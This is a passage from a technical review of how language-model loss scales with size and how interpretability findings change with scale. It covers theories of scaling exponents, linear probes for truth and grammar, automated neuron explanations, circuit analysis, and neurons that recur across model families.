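Follow-up work from 2026 tries to separate the two. In theory, if many layers make similar small corrections with independent errors, averaging over $\ell$ layers reduces the squared error as $1/\ell$. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss in language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth and attributes this to averaging, but notes that other mechanisms could produce the same law. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) describes a rival derivation that starts from a power law in the data. That derivation covers only a simplified, linear form of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens.

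Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, put the pieces together in one formula:

$$L = \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + L_0.$$

The data term comes from the mathematics of training a network to give nearly all the probability to a few tokens. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, both are proportional to $N^{1/3}$. The formula then predicts a parameter exponent of one third, close to Chinchilla's 0.34. The paper also proposes, as a hypothesis that needs more testing, that the exponents are the same for all current language models and that the training text changes only the coefficients $c_m$, $c_\ell$ and $c_D$.

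*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, an overview by Liu, lets the exponents vary and fits them to about 200 of the recovered Chinchilla runs. The width exponent is 0.98 ± 0.08, consistent with the prediction. The depth exponent, 1.2 ± 0.3, is too uncertain to test the prediction well. The data exponent is 0.30 ± 0.01, about three standard errors below the predicted one third. This may be because the derivation concerns training time, which is only roughly proportional to the amount of data.

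### A width at which every feature fits

The $1/m$ law assumes that the network represents every feature. To study when this is true, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained toy networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks had directions for only some of the features, even though all were equally useful. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width they represented all of them. The loss changed little with width below this point and fell approximately as $1/m$ above it.

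The critical width grows in proportion to

$$E \log\frac{F}{E},$$

where $E$ is the average number of features active at once and $F$ is the total number. The total matters surprisingly little. With 50 active features, increasing the total from 10,000 to a million would raise the critical width by a factor of only 1.9.

Extra width can improve a model's concepts in two ways. In a narrow network it mostly adds missing features, and in a wide one it reduces interference between existing features. Rarer features appear last, and frequent ones get more room. Guo and colleagues can't say whether current language models are above or below the critical width for their concepts, because nobody knows how many concepts those models use at once.

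### Exponents from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted data exponents without listing any skills or features, using a theory of how far back in a text a model can use context. Earlier words help to predict the next token, but the statistical link weakens with distance. With little training data, random variation in the sample hides the weak, long-distance links. More data makes them detectable, so the model can use more of the context.

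Two properties of the text determine how quickly this happens. The first is the strength of the correlation between tokens $t$ places apart, which falls as $t^{-\beta}$. The second is the uncertainty about the next token given the previous $t$ tokens (the conditional entropy), which falls towards its limit as $t^{-\gamma}$.

Sampling noise in a training set of $D$ tokens is proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. A correlation is detectable if it is larger than the noise, so the longest useful distance $t^*$ is where

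$$(t^*)^{-\beta} \sim D^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t^* \sim D^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Putting this distance into the law for the remaining uncertainty gives the loss:

$$L - L_\infty \sim (t^*)^{-\gamma} \sim D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use all the context within distance $t^*$, so that most of its remaining error comes from context it can't use yet.

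| Training text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times more data should make the usable context 3.7 times longer and shrink the gap between the loss and its limit by about 35%. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text, and the slopes of the loss curves matched the predictions over most of the range they could test. They also plotted the loss separately for different context lengths. After they rescaled the axes using $\gamma$ and $\beta$, these curves nearly coincided. This is a more demanding test than matching one slope.

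This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because nothing in the formula was adjusted to match the slope of loss against data. The prediction still depends partly on neural networks, because counting every possible context is impractical. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. Several model designs gave consistent values, including two that aren't transformers. For WikiText they used only correlations over short distances, because the correlations followed a different law at longer ones. Even with their largest training sets, models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, and they don't know whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

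Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents depend on the text, whereas Liu and Gore expect an exponent of one third for every text. These results need not conflict, because Liu and Gore's theory concerns models that keep receiving new text, while Cagnetta's models were limited by a fixed amount of it. Cagnetta and colleagues also rescaled the whole loss without subtracting a floor, which tends to lower the exponent.

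### Why the exponent doesn't identify the concepts

Suppose a developer makes a model eight times larger and the loss above the floor halves, which corresponds to a parameter exponent of one third. If the model learns discrete skills with $\alpha = 1/3$, it now has eight times as many, and its existing skills are unchanged. If the loss instead comes from interference, and the developer doubled both width and depth, the model has the same concepts as before, but the squared overlaps between their directions are half as large. The loss curve is the same in both cases, but a concept such as "this text is JavaScript" is either missing or fully learned in the first case, while in the second it is present from the start and becomes more separated from other concepts with every increase in size.

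Data exponents are just as ambiguous. The theory of discrete skills gives TinyStories' exponent of 0.185 if $\alpha$ is 0.227, and WikiText's 0.141 if $\alpha$ is 0.164. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ independently for either text, so both curves could reflect either a list of skills or a lengthening context. A power law in the loss doesn't require one in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that Barkeshli's group found power-law losses for networks trained on random walks, which had no explicit power-law structure.

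The theories may also all be true. A network could learn to use longer contexts as its training data grows, and store the resulting features with less interference as its width grows. But if several mechanisms contribute to one curve, we can infer even less about each one from its exponent. Liu makes a related conjecture that, of two models with equal loss, a wide one might be better at recalling knowledge and a deep one better at reasoning. Loss curves could not refute this conjecture.

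An exponent also does not measure any of the four kinds of concept quality. The superposition theory comes closest, but it concerns the average overlap between features. That average can fall even if one concept becomes more entangled while the others separate. Average overlap also does not measure whether the model uses a concept or whether people could understand it.

### Measurements that could separate the theories

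The most direct test would be to train models of several widths on the same text, with several random seeds for each width, and measure the same named concepts in every model instead of the average. If concepts are learned as discrete skills, each should be absent below some model size and change little above it. Under superposition, concepts should improve gradually, with squared overlaps falling as $1/m$.

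Changing the training text would help to separate the effect of a skill's frequency from the effect of distance. The text could make two skills useful equally often, with one depending on a word 5 tokens back and the other on a word 50 tokens back. If frequency alone determines when a model learns a skill, the model should learn both after about the same amount of text. Under Cagnetta's theory, the second should need $10^{2\beta}$ times as much data, or about 58 times as much using the $\beta$ for TinyStories.

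Counting how many features a model represents at each width, and separately measuring their overlaps, would also help. The extra width is mostly adding concepts if the count rises while the overlaps stay about the same, and mostly reducing interference if the overlaps shrink while the count stays steady. Token directions are easy to count, but counting them doesn't show what happens to broader concepts, whose directions researchers first have to find in the activations. Guo and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders for this but did not try it.

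## Probes for truth, grammar and other named concepts

Researchers can look for a named concept, such as truth, in a model's activations without first listing all of the model's features. They train a probe on the activations from a set of labelled examples. The probe's accuracy measures how well the concept can be decoded, and several groups have compared this accuracy across models of different sizes.

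### How a linear probe works

Researchers look for a representation of truth by running a model on true and false statements and recording its activations at one layer, usually at the end of each statement. They then fit a linear probe, which is a direction in activation space that separates the true statements from the false ones.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation for true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for false ones, the direction is

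$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

The researchers subtract the overall average from every activation, leaving $x$, and the probe labels a statement true if $\theta \cdot x > 0$. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 3) for false ones. Then $\theta$ is (2, −2) and the overall average is (2, 2). A new statement with activation (2.5, 1) gives $x$ = (0.5, −1), and $\theta \cdot x = 1 + 2 = 3$, so the probe labels it true.

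Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, called this a mass-mean probe. The more common method, logistic regression, adjusts the direction until it separates the training examples as well as possible. If another feature's direction overlaps with the direction for truth, logistic regression tilts the probe to avoid the interference. This may improve the probe's accuracy, but the probe no longer points along the direction for truth.

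A probe's high accuracy on its training examples is weak evidence that it has found the concept, because a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can reproduce almost any labelling of up to $d + 1$ points, including random labels. Researchers therefore test probes on fresh examples. Fresh examples from the same source are still a weak test, because they may share accidental clues with the training examples.

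In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, the true ones tend to be more probable text, as long as they don't contain "not". For statements of the form "The city of Baghdad is in China", the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text was 0.85, so a probe that detected only probable text would do well on new statements of this kind. When the statements contain "not", the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is a likely ending for "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. A probe for probable text would get many of these wrong, but a probe for truth should still work. Accuracy on new kinds of text is therefore better evidence that a probe has found the intended concept than accuracy on the original kind.

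### Grammar and truth in larger models

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, measured transfer in 25 models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained mass-mean probes on 1,600 sentences at a time from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They tested the probes on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, each of which covers one kind of grammatical contrast, such as "These dogs like to jump" against "These dogs likes to jump".

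They repeated this 100 times for each model and also trained control probes on shuffled labels. A probe succeeded on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than the control's and at least five percentage points above it. By this standard, probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%) in Pythia-14m and on 63 (94.0%) in Qwen3-14B. They succeeded on at least 27 datasets in every model except Pythia-14m. In a related experiment with 40 of the datasets, model size accounted for 59% of the variation in success rates between models.

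A success rate of 94% means that 94% of probes passed an accuracy threshold, not that they were 94% accurate. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes classified about 67% of English sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Like exact match, the success rate can exaggerate a change because of its threshold. A probe whose accuracy rose from 54% in one model to 56% in the next would go from failure to success. Li and Kim used only each model's final layer, and another layer might have given higher scores.

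They have good evidence that their probes weren't just detecting probable text. In one experiment, they trained probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their collection and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that detected only probability would have learned to label sentences backwards, but average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model.

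Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and found that the probes generally transferred better in the larger models. For example, they trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes labelled more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly.

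The main directions of variation in the activations suggest why. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a probe trained on one kind could label the other backwards. The largest model separated true from false in the same direction for both kinds.

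That is a plausible account of a concept becoming more general with scale, but three model sizes are too few to show the shape of the curve. The statements were also simple and uncontroversial, so the probes could have detected what people commonly believe instead of what is true.

### A gain caused by the baseline

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model is about to recall a fact correctly. The prompts asked for facts about films, songs, cities and football players, such as the director of *Inception*, and the probes used the activations just before the answer.

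They labelled a fact "known" if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if fewer were. This definition of knowing is generous, since a model will rarely produce its 400th most probable token. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. The last column, AUC, is the probability that the probe scores a random known fact above a random forgotten one, so 0.5 is chance.

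| Model | Probe accuracy | Baseline | Gain | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 | 0.842 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 | 0.857 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.846 |

The probe's gain over the baseline rose with each increase in model size, but above 1.4 billion parameters the probe's accuracy fell. The gain kept growing because the baseline, which always guesses "forgotten", lost accuracy faster as larger Pythia models recalled more of the facts. Tamoyan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the rising gain as evidence of more robust representations in larger models.

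AUC doesn't depend on how common each label is, and it hardly changed above 1.4 billion parameters. The results therefore suggest a minimum model size for this concept, between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and no clear improvement after that. Tamoyan and colleagues also conclude that the strength of the signal isn't proportional to scale. The same problem with the gain appears in reverse in Gemma 2, another model family, where the gain fell from 0.311 at 2 billion parameters to 0.265 at 9 billion, while AUC rose slightly, from 0.896 to 0.903.

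Some changes to the prompt reduced the probes' accuracy more than others. In the smaller Gemma model, accuracy fell from 0.820 to 0.797 when the name was in double quotation marks, and to 0.650 when other facts about the same film, song, city or player came first.

### Probes that fail on new essays

Some concepts transfer much worse. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) trained probes to judge how well an essay's writer knew a foreign language. It used seven embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and 6,049 learner essays from nine collections in seven languages. A probe scores 1 if it agrees perfectly with the essays' official levels and 0 if it agrees only as often as expected by chance.

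The probes scored an average of 0.587 on new essays from the collections they were trained on. When Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan left an entire collection out of the training data and tested on it, the average was 0.379. A simple model that used only the length of the essay, its sentences and its words scored 0.446 and 0.336 on the two tests, so the probes were only slightly better than this model on new collections.

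In these essay collections, a writer's level was easy to guess just from which language an essay was written in. In the Italian collection, 96% of the essays were at the elementary or lower intermediate level (A2 or B1 on the European scale). In one of the English collections, 76% were at upper intermediate level or above. A probe that detected only the language could therefore predict level well on the familiar collections, but the language would be a useless or misleading clue on a new one.

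Three of the embedding models, all from the Qwen3 family, had the same design and training data and differed only in size. The table gives their scores, averaged over five types of probe.

| Model size | Familiar collections, best layer | Familiar, all layers | New collections, best layer | New, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.684 | 0.626 | 0.427 | 0.384 |
| 4 billion | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.452 | 0.372 |
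| 8 billion | 0.712 | 0.643 | 0.453 | 0.352 |

On new datasets, probe scores rise slightly with model size when taken from the best layer but fall when averaged over all layers. The best-layer scores are probably too high, because choosing a layer by its test score favors layers that scored well by chance.

Part of the decline may come from the probes. The largest Qwen3 model produces 4,096 numbers per essay, compared with 1,024 for the smallest. The training set for the familiar collections had about 4,800 essays, and with nearly as many numbers as examples, ordinary linear regression tends to fit noise. Even on the familiar collections, the linear regression probe's average score across layers was 0.531 on the largest model and 0.624 on the smallest.

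### Concepts that change in other ways

Even when a concept can be decoded, larger models may not separate it from other concepts any better than smaller models do. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A wellbeing probe, for instance, is a direction that distinguishes happy-sounding responses from sad-sounding ones. They also asked the models to rate these states from 0 to 9 during conversations, and checked whether each rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three.

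It did so in 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept, compared with about 8 expected from picking a probe at random. A finer comparison found a slight preference for the right probe. As models grew, this preference stayed about the same in the LLaMA family and declined in Gemma, but in both families, models' ratings of themselves became more distinct from their ratings of the user. Martorell and Bianchi had only three LLaMA sizes and four Gemma sizes.

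*The Geometry of Thought*, a preprint by Anderson (2026), reports different results for different subjects. Anderson recorded activations while Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote out their reasoning, and counted how many dimensions captured 95% of the variation.

| Subject | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |

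Activations for programming problems formed much clearer groups in the larger model. Anderson describes these changes as phase transitions, but comparing two model sizes can't show whether a change is sudden or gradual. The models also came from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so training could explain some of the difference. The dimension count of 501 in three of the six cells may be a limit of the method rather than a real count. Even if the number of dimensions used for law really did fall, that alone doesn't make a concept easier to decode, better separated, more used or more intelligible.

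### Fitting a curve to probe errors

None of these six studies fitted a power law to its results or used results from smaller models to predict a probe's score in a larger one. Li and Kim reported correlations with the logarithm of model size, Martorell and Bianchi fitted straight lines against it, and the others compared a few sizes. A correlation shows that scores tend to rise with size, but not what curve they follow.

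As in the first section's example, the quantity to fit is the error rate, here with a floor:

$$1 - \text{accuracy} = e + cN^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $e$ is the error that would remain at any model size, for example because some labels are wrong. If two labels are equally common, a probe has an error of 0.5 on a model that lacks the concept, so the law can apply only to models in which the probe clearly beats chance.

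The Pythia figures from Tamoyan and colleagues allow a rough test of power-law extrapolation, with AUC in place of accuracy. 1 − AUC is 0.449 at 70 million parameters and 0.158 at 1.4 billion. A power law without a floor through these two points has an exponent of −0.35 and predicts 0.091 at 6.9 billion parameters and 0.075 at 12 billion. The measured values were 0.143 and 0.154, so the error for the largest model was about twice the prediction. The smallest model was barely above chance and probably doesn't belong in the fit, but without it there is no decline to extrapolate.

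Whether a power law fits may also depend on the measure. Martorell and Bianchi report how far apart two groups are as $d$, the distance between their averages along the probe's direction divided by the spread within each group. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off is halfway between them, the error rate is

$$\Phi(-d/2),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Suppose that $d$ follows a power law and grows by a factor of 1.5 with each tenfold increase in parameters.

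| Parameters | Separation $d$ | Actual error | Error predicted by a power law through the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| $10^9$ | 1.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| $10^{10}$ | 2.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| $10^{11}$ | 3.38 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The separation follows a power law exactly, but the error falls more and more steeply on logarithmic axes. Researchers would have to choose the measure before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could keep trying measures until one gave a straight line.

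A fair test would use a single model family trained on the same text, because differences in training data could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of size. Li and Kim, for example, trained probes on English and tested them on other languages. The success rate fell only slightly in Llama models, whose developers deliberately included many languages, but drastically in OLMo-7B, a model of similar size whose developers did not deliberately train it on those languages. Training data may not fully explain the difference, because the rate also fell drastically in a Qwen3 model whose developers had included many languages.

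Pythia is well suited to such a test because its models differ in size but not in training text. Li and Kim have probe results for nine Pythia sizes, so someone could fit a curve to the results from the smaller models and predict the result for the one with 12 billion parameters. The resulting law would describe the effect of size with data held fixed, so it might not hold when developers increase both.

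The test should also use the same probing method and labelled examples for every model, whereas Tamoyan and colleagues' definition of a known fact gives each model its own labels. Researchers should choose the layer by a rule fixed in advance or by using separate data. They should also refit the probe with shuffled labels to check that wider activations alone don't raise the score, and measure errors on kinds of text that the probe wasn't trained on.

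### Decodable information that a model may not use

Even a perfect curve of this kind would show only how well a probe can decode a concept. The main objection to probing, raised in the first section, is that later layers may ignore the information a probe finds.

Li and Kim's results show that decodability and behaviour can change at different rates as models get larger. They gave each model pairs of sentences and picked the grammatical one in two ways, by the probe's score and by the probability the model gave each sentence, which reflects what the model would write. In small models, the probe did worse than the probabilities by up to 13.4 percentage points, but in some larger models it did better by up to 6.9. Neither Li and Kim nor Tamoyan and colleagues altered the activations to see whether the output changed.

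Marks and Tegmark first copied activations from a run on a true statement about Toronto into a run on a false one about Chicago, to find which ones influenced whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". Some of the influential activations were at the end of the statement. In the main experiment, the researchers shifted these activations along a probe's direction, far enough that the probe would give the average false statement the same score as the average true one. They also did the reverse for true statements.

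They measured the result as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.42, the effect is $1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85$. An effect of 1 means the model treats false statements like true ones. The table gives the effects for statements about Spanish words, with probes trained on other text.

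| Probe and training text | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, city statements with and without "not" | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mass-mean, the same statements | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mass-mean, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The logistic and mass-mean probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements but had very different effects in the 13-billion-parameter model. So a probe's accuracy doesn't predict how much its direction affects the model. The trend with size also depends on the probe, since the larger model seems to use truth much more than the smaller one when measured with logistic regression, but slightly less when measured with mass-mean probes.

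The mass-mean effects are strong evidence that something along these directions influences the answer, but it's less clear that it is truth. The direction in the last row of the table comes from text with no true or false statements, only probable or improbable endings, and its false-to-true effect is nearly as large. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so these statements can't separate the two well. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would be a stricter test.

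Adding a direction also shows only that a model can respond to it. To test whether the model normally relies on the direction, researchers would have to remove it and measure how much performance drops, as in the necessity score from the first section.

Martorell and Bianchi shifted activations along their probes and changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations. As a check, they also tried shifts of the same size in 20 random directions for the two smallest LLaMA models. Only four of the eight probe effects were larger than all the random ones. In the other four cases, at least one random shift changed the rating as much as the probe did, or more.

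## Single neurons and circuits in larger models

Researchers use a probe to look for a concept they chose in advance. They can also pick a neuron and work out what it responds to. If larger models separate their concepts more cleanly, their neurons should be easier to explain. Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied how neural networks work internally, expected this to hold over only part of the range of model sizes. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes his view, and Olah commented that the account was pretty accurate.

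### Olah's valley

The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Olah expected somewhat stronger models to be much harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations instead. Still stronger models have room for the proper concepts, so interpretability should rise again until about human-level performance. After that, Olah thought, models would move to concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people, and interpretability would fall again. Hubinger suspected that this second fall might not happen if people had AI systems to help them.

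Olah's evidence came from image classifiers. He had found InceptionV1, from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, from 2012. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has only about a twelfth as many parameters, so the example doesn't show that larger models are easier to interpret. Hubinger's account also doesn't include a size or accuracy at which the valley should end.

Daniel Filan, in a review posted under Hubinger's account, thought this evidence was weak because nobody had worked out how the classifiers built their seemingly human concepts. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still be hard to find in a network. For example, neuroscientists can't recover a person's ideas from the wiring of their brain, even when other people understand those ideas easily.

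### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

Testing the curve on language models requires a measure of interpretability that works on thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) built one in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by having GPT-4 explain the neurons. They applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

For each neuron, GPT-4 received the 20 passages, out of 50,000, on which the neuron was most active, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Then, using only this explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on every token of a test passage. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation was no help.

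Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1, where the 9 is for "blue" and the 1 is for "red". If the explanation is "words for colours", GPT-4 might predict 0, 0, 8, 0 and 8. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.70, even though the explanation is too broad. A stricter score replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, because the stricter score takes much more computation.

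The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. Of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons weren't very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, that the scores "plummet" as the model under study grows.

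This fall in scores is the opposite of a rise out of the valley, but the scores depend on GPT-4 as well as on the neurons. They rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. The fall could mean that neurons in larger models mix more unrelated concepts, so that the concepts are less separated. It could also mean that the neurons respond to single concepts that are only harder to understand, because a short sentence can't capture them or people have no words for them. OpenAI suspects that later layers are harder to explain, which would also lower the average score for models with more layers.

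Another experiment suggests that neurons may be the wrong thing to explain. Bills and colleagues searched one layer's activations for directions, adjusting each to raise its explanation's score. Explanations of these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Part of that gap arises because the search optimised the same score used in the comparison. Still, the layer had explainable patterns that its single neurons didn't show.

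Even explanations with good scores may be less accurate than those scores suggest. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated each explanation as a claim that a neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others. They also tested whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. The explanations in which GPT-4 had been most confident had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

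### People and image classifiers

Vision models, Olah's field, allow a more direct test because people can judge images quickly. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 participants about 767 units in nine image models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. This task is close to the measure of intelligibility in the first section.

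Neither model size nor training set size affected how well people did. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network in Olah's example. So his comparison with AlexNet may have been right, but the trend didn't continue.

The nine models differ in design and training as well as size, so any effect of size is hard to isolate. A sample of about 85 units per model also gives better evidence about typical units than about rare, unusually clear ones. *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* replaces the participants with an automatic measure, so researchers can test far more units.

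### Circuits in Chinchilla and Pythia

A model's later layers combine what single neurons detect. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. Researchers find circuits by tracing which components change the model's answer. The components are mostly MLP layers, which process each token separately, and attention heads, which copy particular information from one token to another.

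Most early circuit studies used small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has worked out the answer's content. The methods still worked, and the researchers used them to find a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that determine the letter.

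Explaining what those components did was harder. Some of the heads seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, such as "second item". This explanation fit fairly well on ordinary questions, but only partly when the researchers replaced the labels A to D with random ones.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across model sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on simple tasks, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Models of different sizes learned a task after about the same number of training tokens and often solved it with the same kinds of attention heads and the same overall procedure. Larger models tended to use more components.

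These results are more encouraging than the neuron scores, because an explanation of a small model may carry over to a larger one. But researchers chose the tasks because they were simple, and larger models may handle harder tasks with circuits that the small ones lack. Neither study fitted a scaling law to explanation quality.

### Matching neurons between models

Average scores can hide a minority of neurons that behave differently. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for such a minority without relying on explanations of individual neurons. They searched for what they call Rosetta neurons, which recur in independently trained models. A quirk of one training run is unlikely to appear in another, so a recurring neuron probably reflects something in the data.

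Dravid and colleagues ran the same 10 million tokens of the Pile through two models of similar size from different families and recorded the activations of every neuron in the MLP layers. Because the families split text into tokens differently, the researchers divided the text only where both models have a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activations over each resulting segment.

For neuron $u$ in one model and neuron $v$ in the other, they then computed the correlation over all these stretches:

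$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{u_t - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_t - \mu_v}{\sigma_v},$$

where $T$ is the number of stretches, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's average and standard deviation. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's best partner in the whole opposite model. If $v$ is the best partner for $u$, but $v$ correlates more strongly with some other neuron, there is no match.

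The rule sets no minimum correlation, so in principle it could match many neurons that are only slightly alike. If two models had $n$ neurons each and all the correlations were independent random numbers, a given pair of neurons, one from each model, would be each other's best match with probability $1/(2n-1)$. About $n/2$ of the $n^2$ pairs would therefore match by chance, and the number of false matches would grow in proportion to model size.

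Dravid and colleagues checked for chance matches in two ways. They applied the same procedure to untrained networks with random starting values, and found few matches and no trend with size. They also compared pairs of trained models after shuffling the text positions of one, so that its activations no longer lined up with the other's. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number again did not grow steadily with size. In practice, chance correlations are evidently far from independent, probably because neurons within a model resemble one another.

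The controls are good evidence that recurring neurons come from what both models learned from text, but not that every matched pair shares a concept a person would recognise.

### Fifty times more neurons

The number of recurring neurons $|R|$ followed a power law in the number of neurons $x$, averaged over the two models:

$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families, and $R^2$, the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, was around 0.99. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

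| Exponent $\alpha$ | Growth in recurring neurons over the range | Final share of all neurons, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 0.31 |

With an exponent of 0.6, a model with fifty times as many neurons has about 10.5 times as many recurring ones ($50^{0.6} \approx 10.5$), so their share of the total falls to about a fifth of what it was. The exponent for parameters would be lower, about 0.4 if width and depth grow together, because the number of neurons then rises roughly as the number of parameters to the power two thirds. A model with ten times the parameters would have about 2.5 times as many recurring neurons.

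The exponents stayed in a narrow range when Dravid and colleagues loosened the matching rule to accept pairs in which each neuron was among the other's several best partners, although this raised the counts. The same trend appeared when they required a neuron to recur in three families. They also matched networks that recognise images with networks that generate them, and found exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 across models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

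In one family of image models, DINOv3, the counts didn't rise steadily with size, although they did in its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3's training added a step that keeps intermediate activations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changed how its neurons are organised. If so, the law depends on the training method and might not hold under a new one.

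An $R^2$ of 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks, because each comparison has few data points. There are six pairs of models for Pythia and OPT, five for OPT and Qwen2.5, and three for Pythia and GPT-2. Suppose the logarithm of the count rises by 0.7 over one tenfold increase in neurons and by 0.5 over the next. The growth is slowing, but a straight line fitted to these three points still has an $R^2$ of 0.99.

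Dravid and colleagues fitted each line to all its pairs, without holding back a larger pair to test the fit. Their data could support a small test of this kind, by fitting the law to the four smaller pairs of OPT and Qwen2.5 models and predicting the count for the largest pair, whose models have 30 and 32 billion parameters.

### Why the recurring share shrinks

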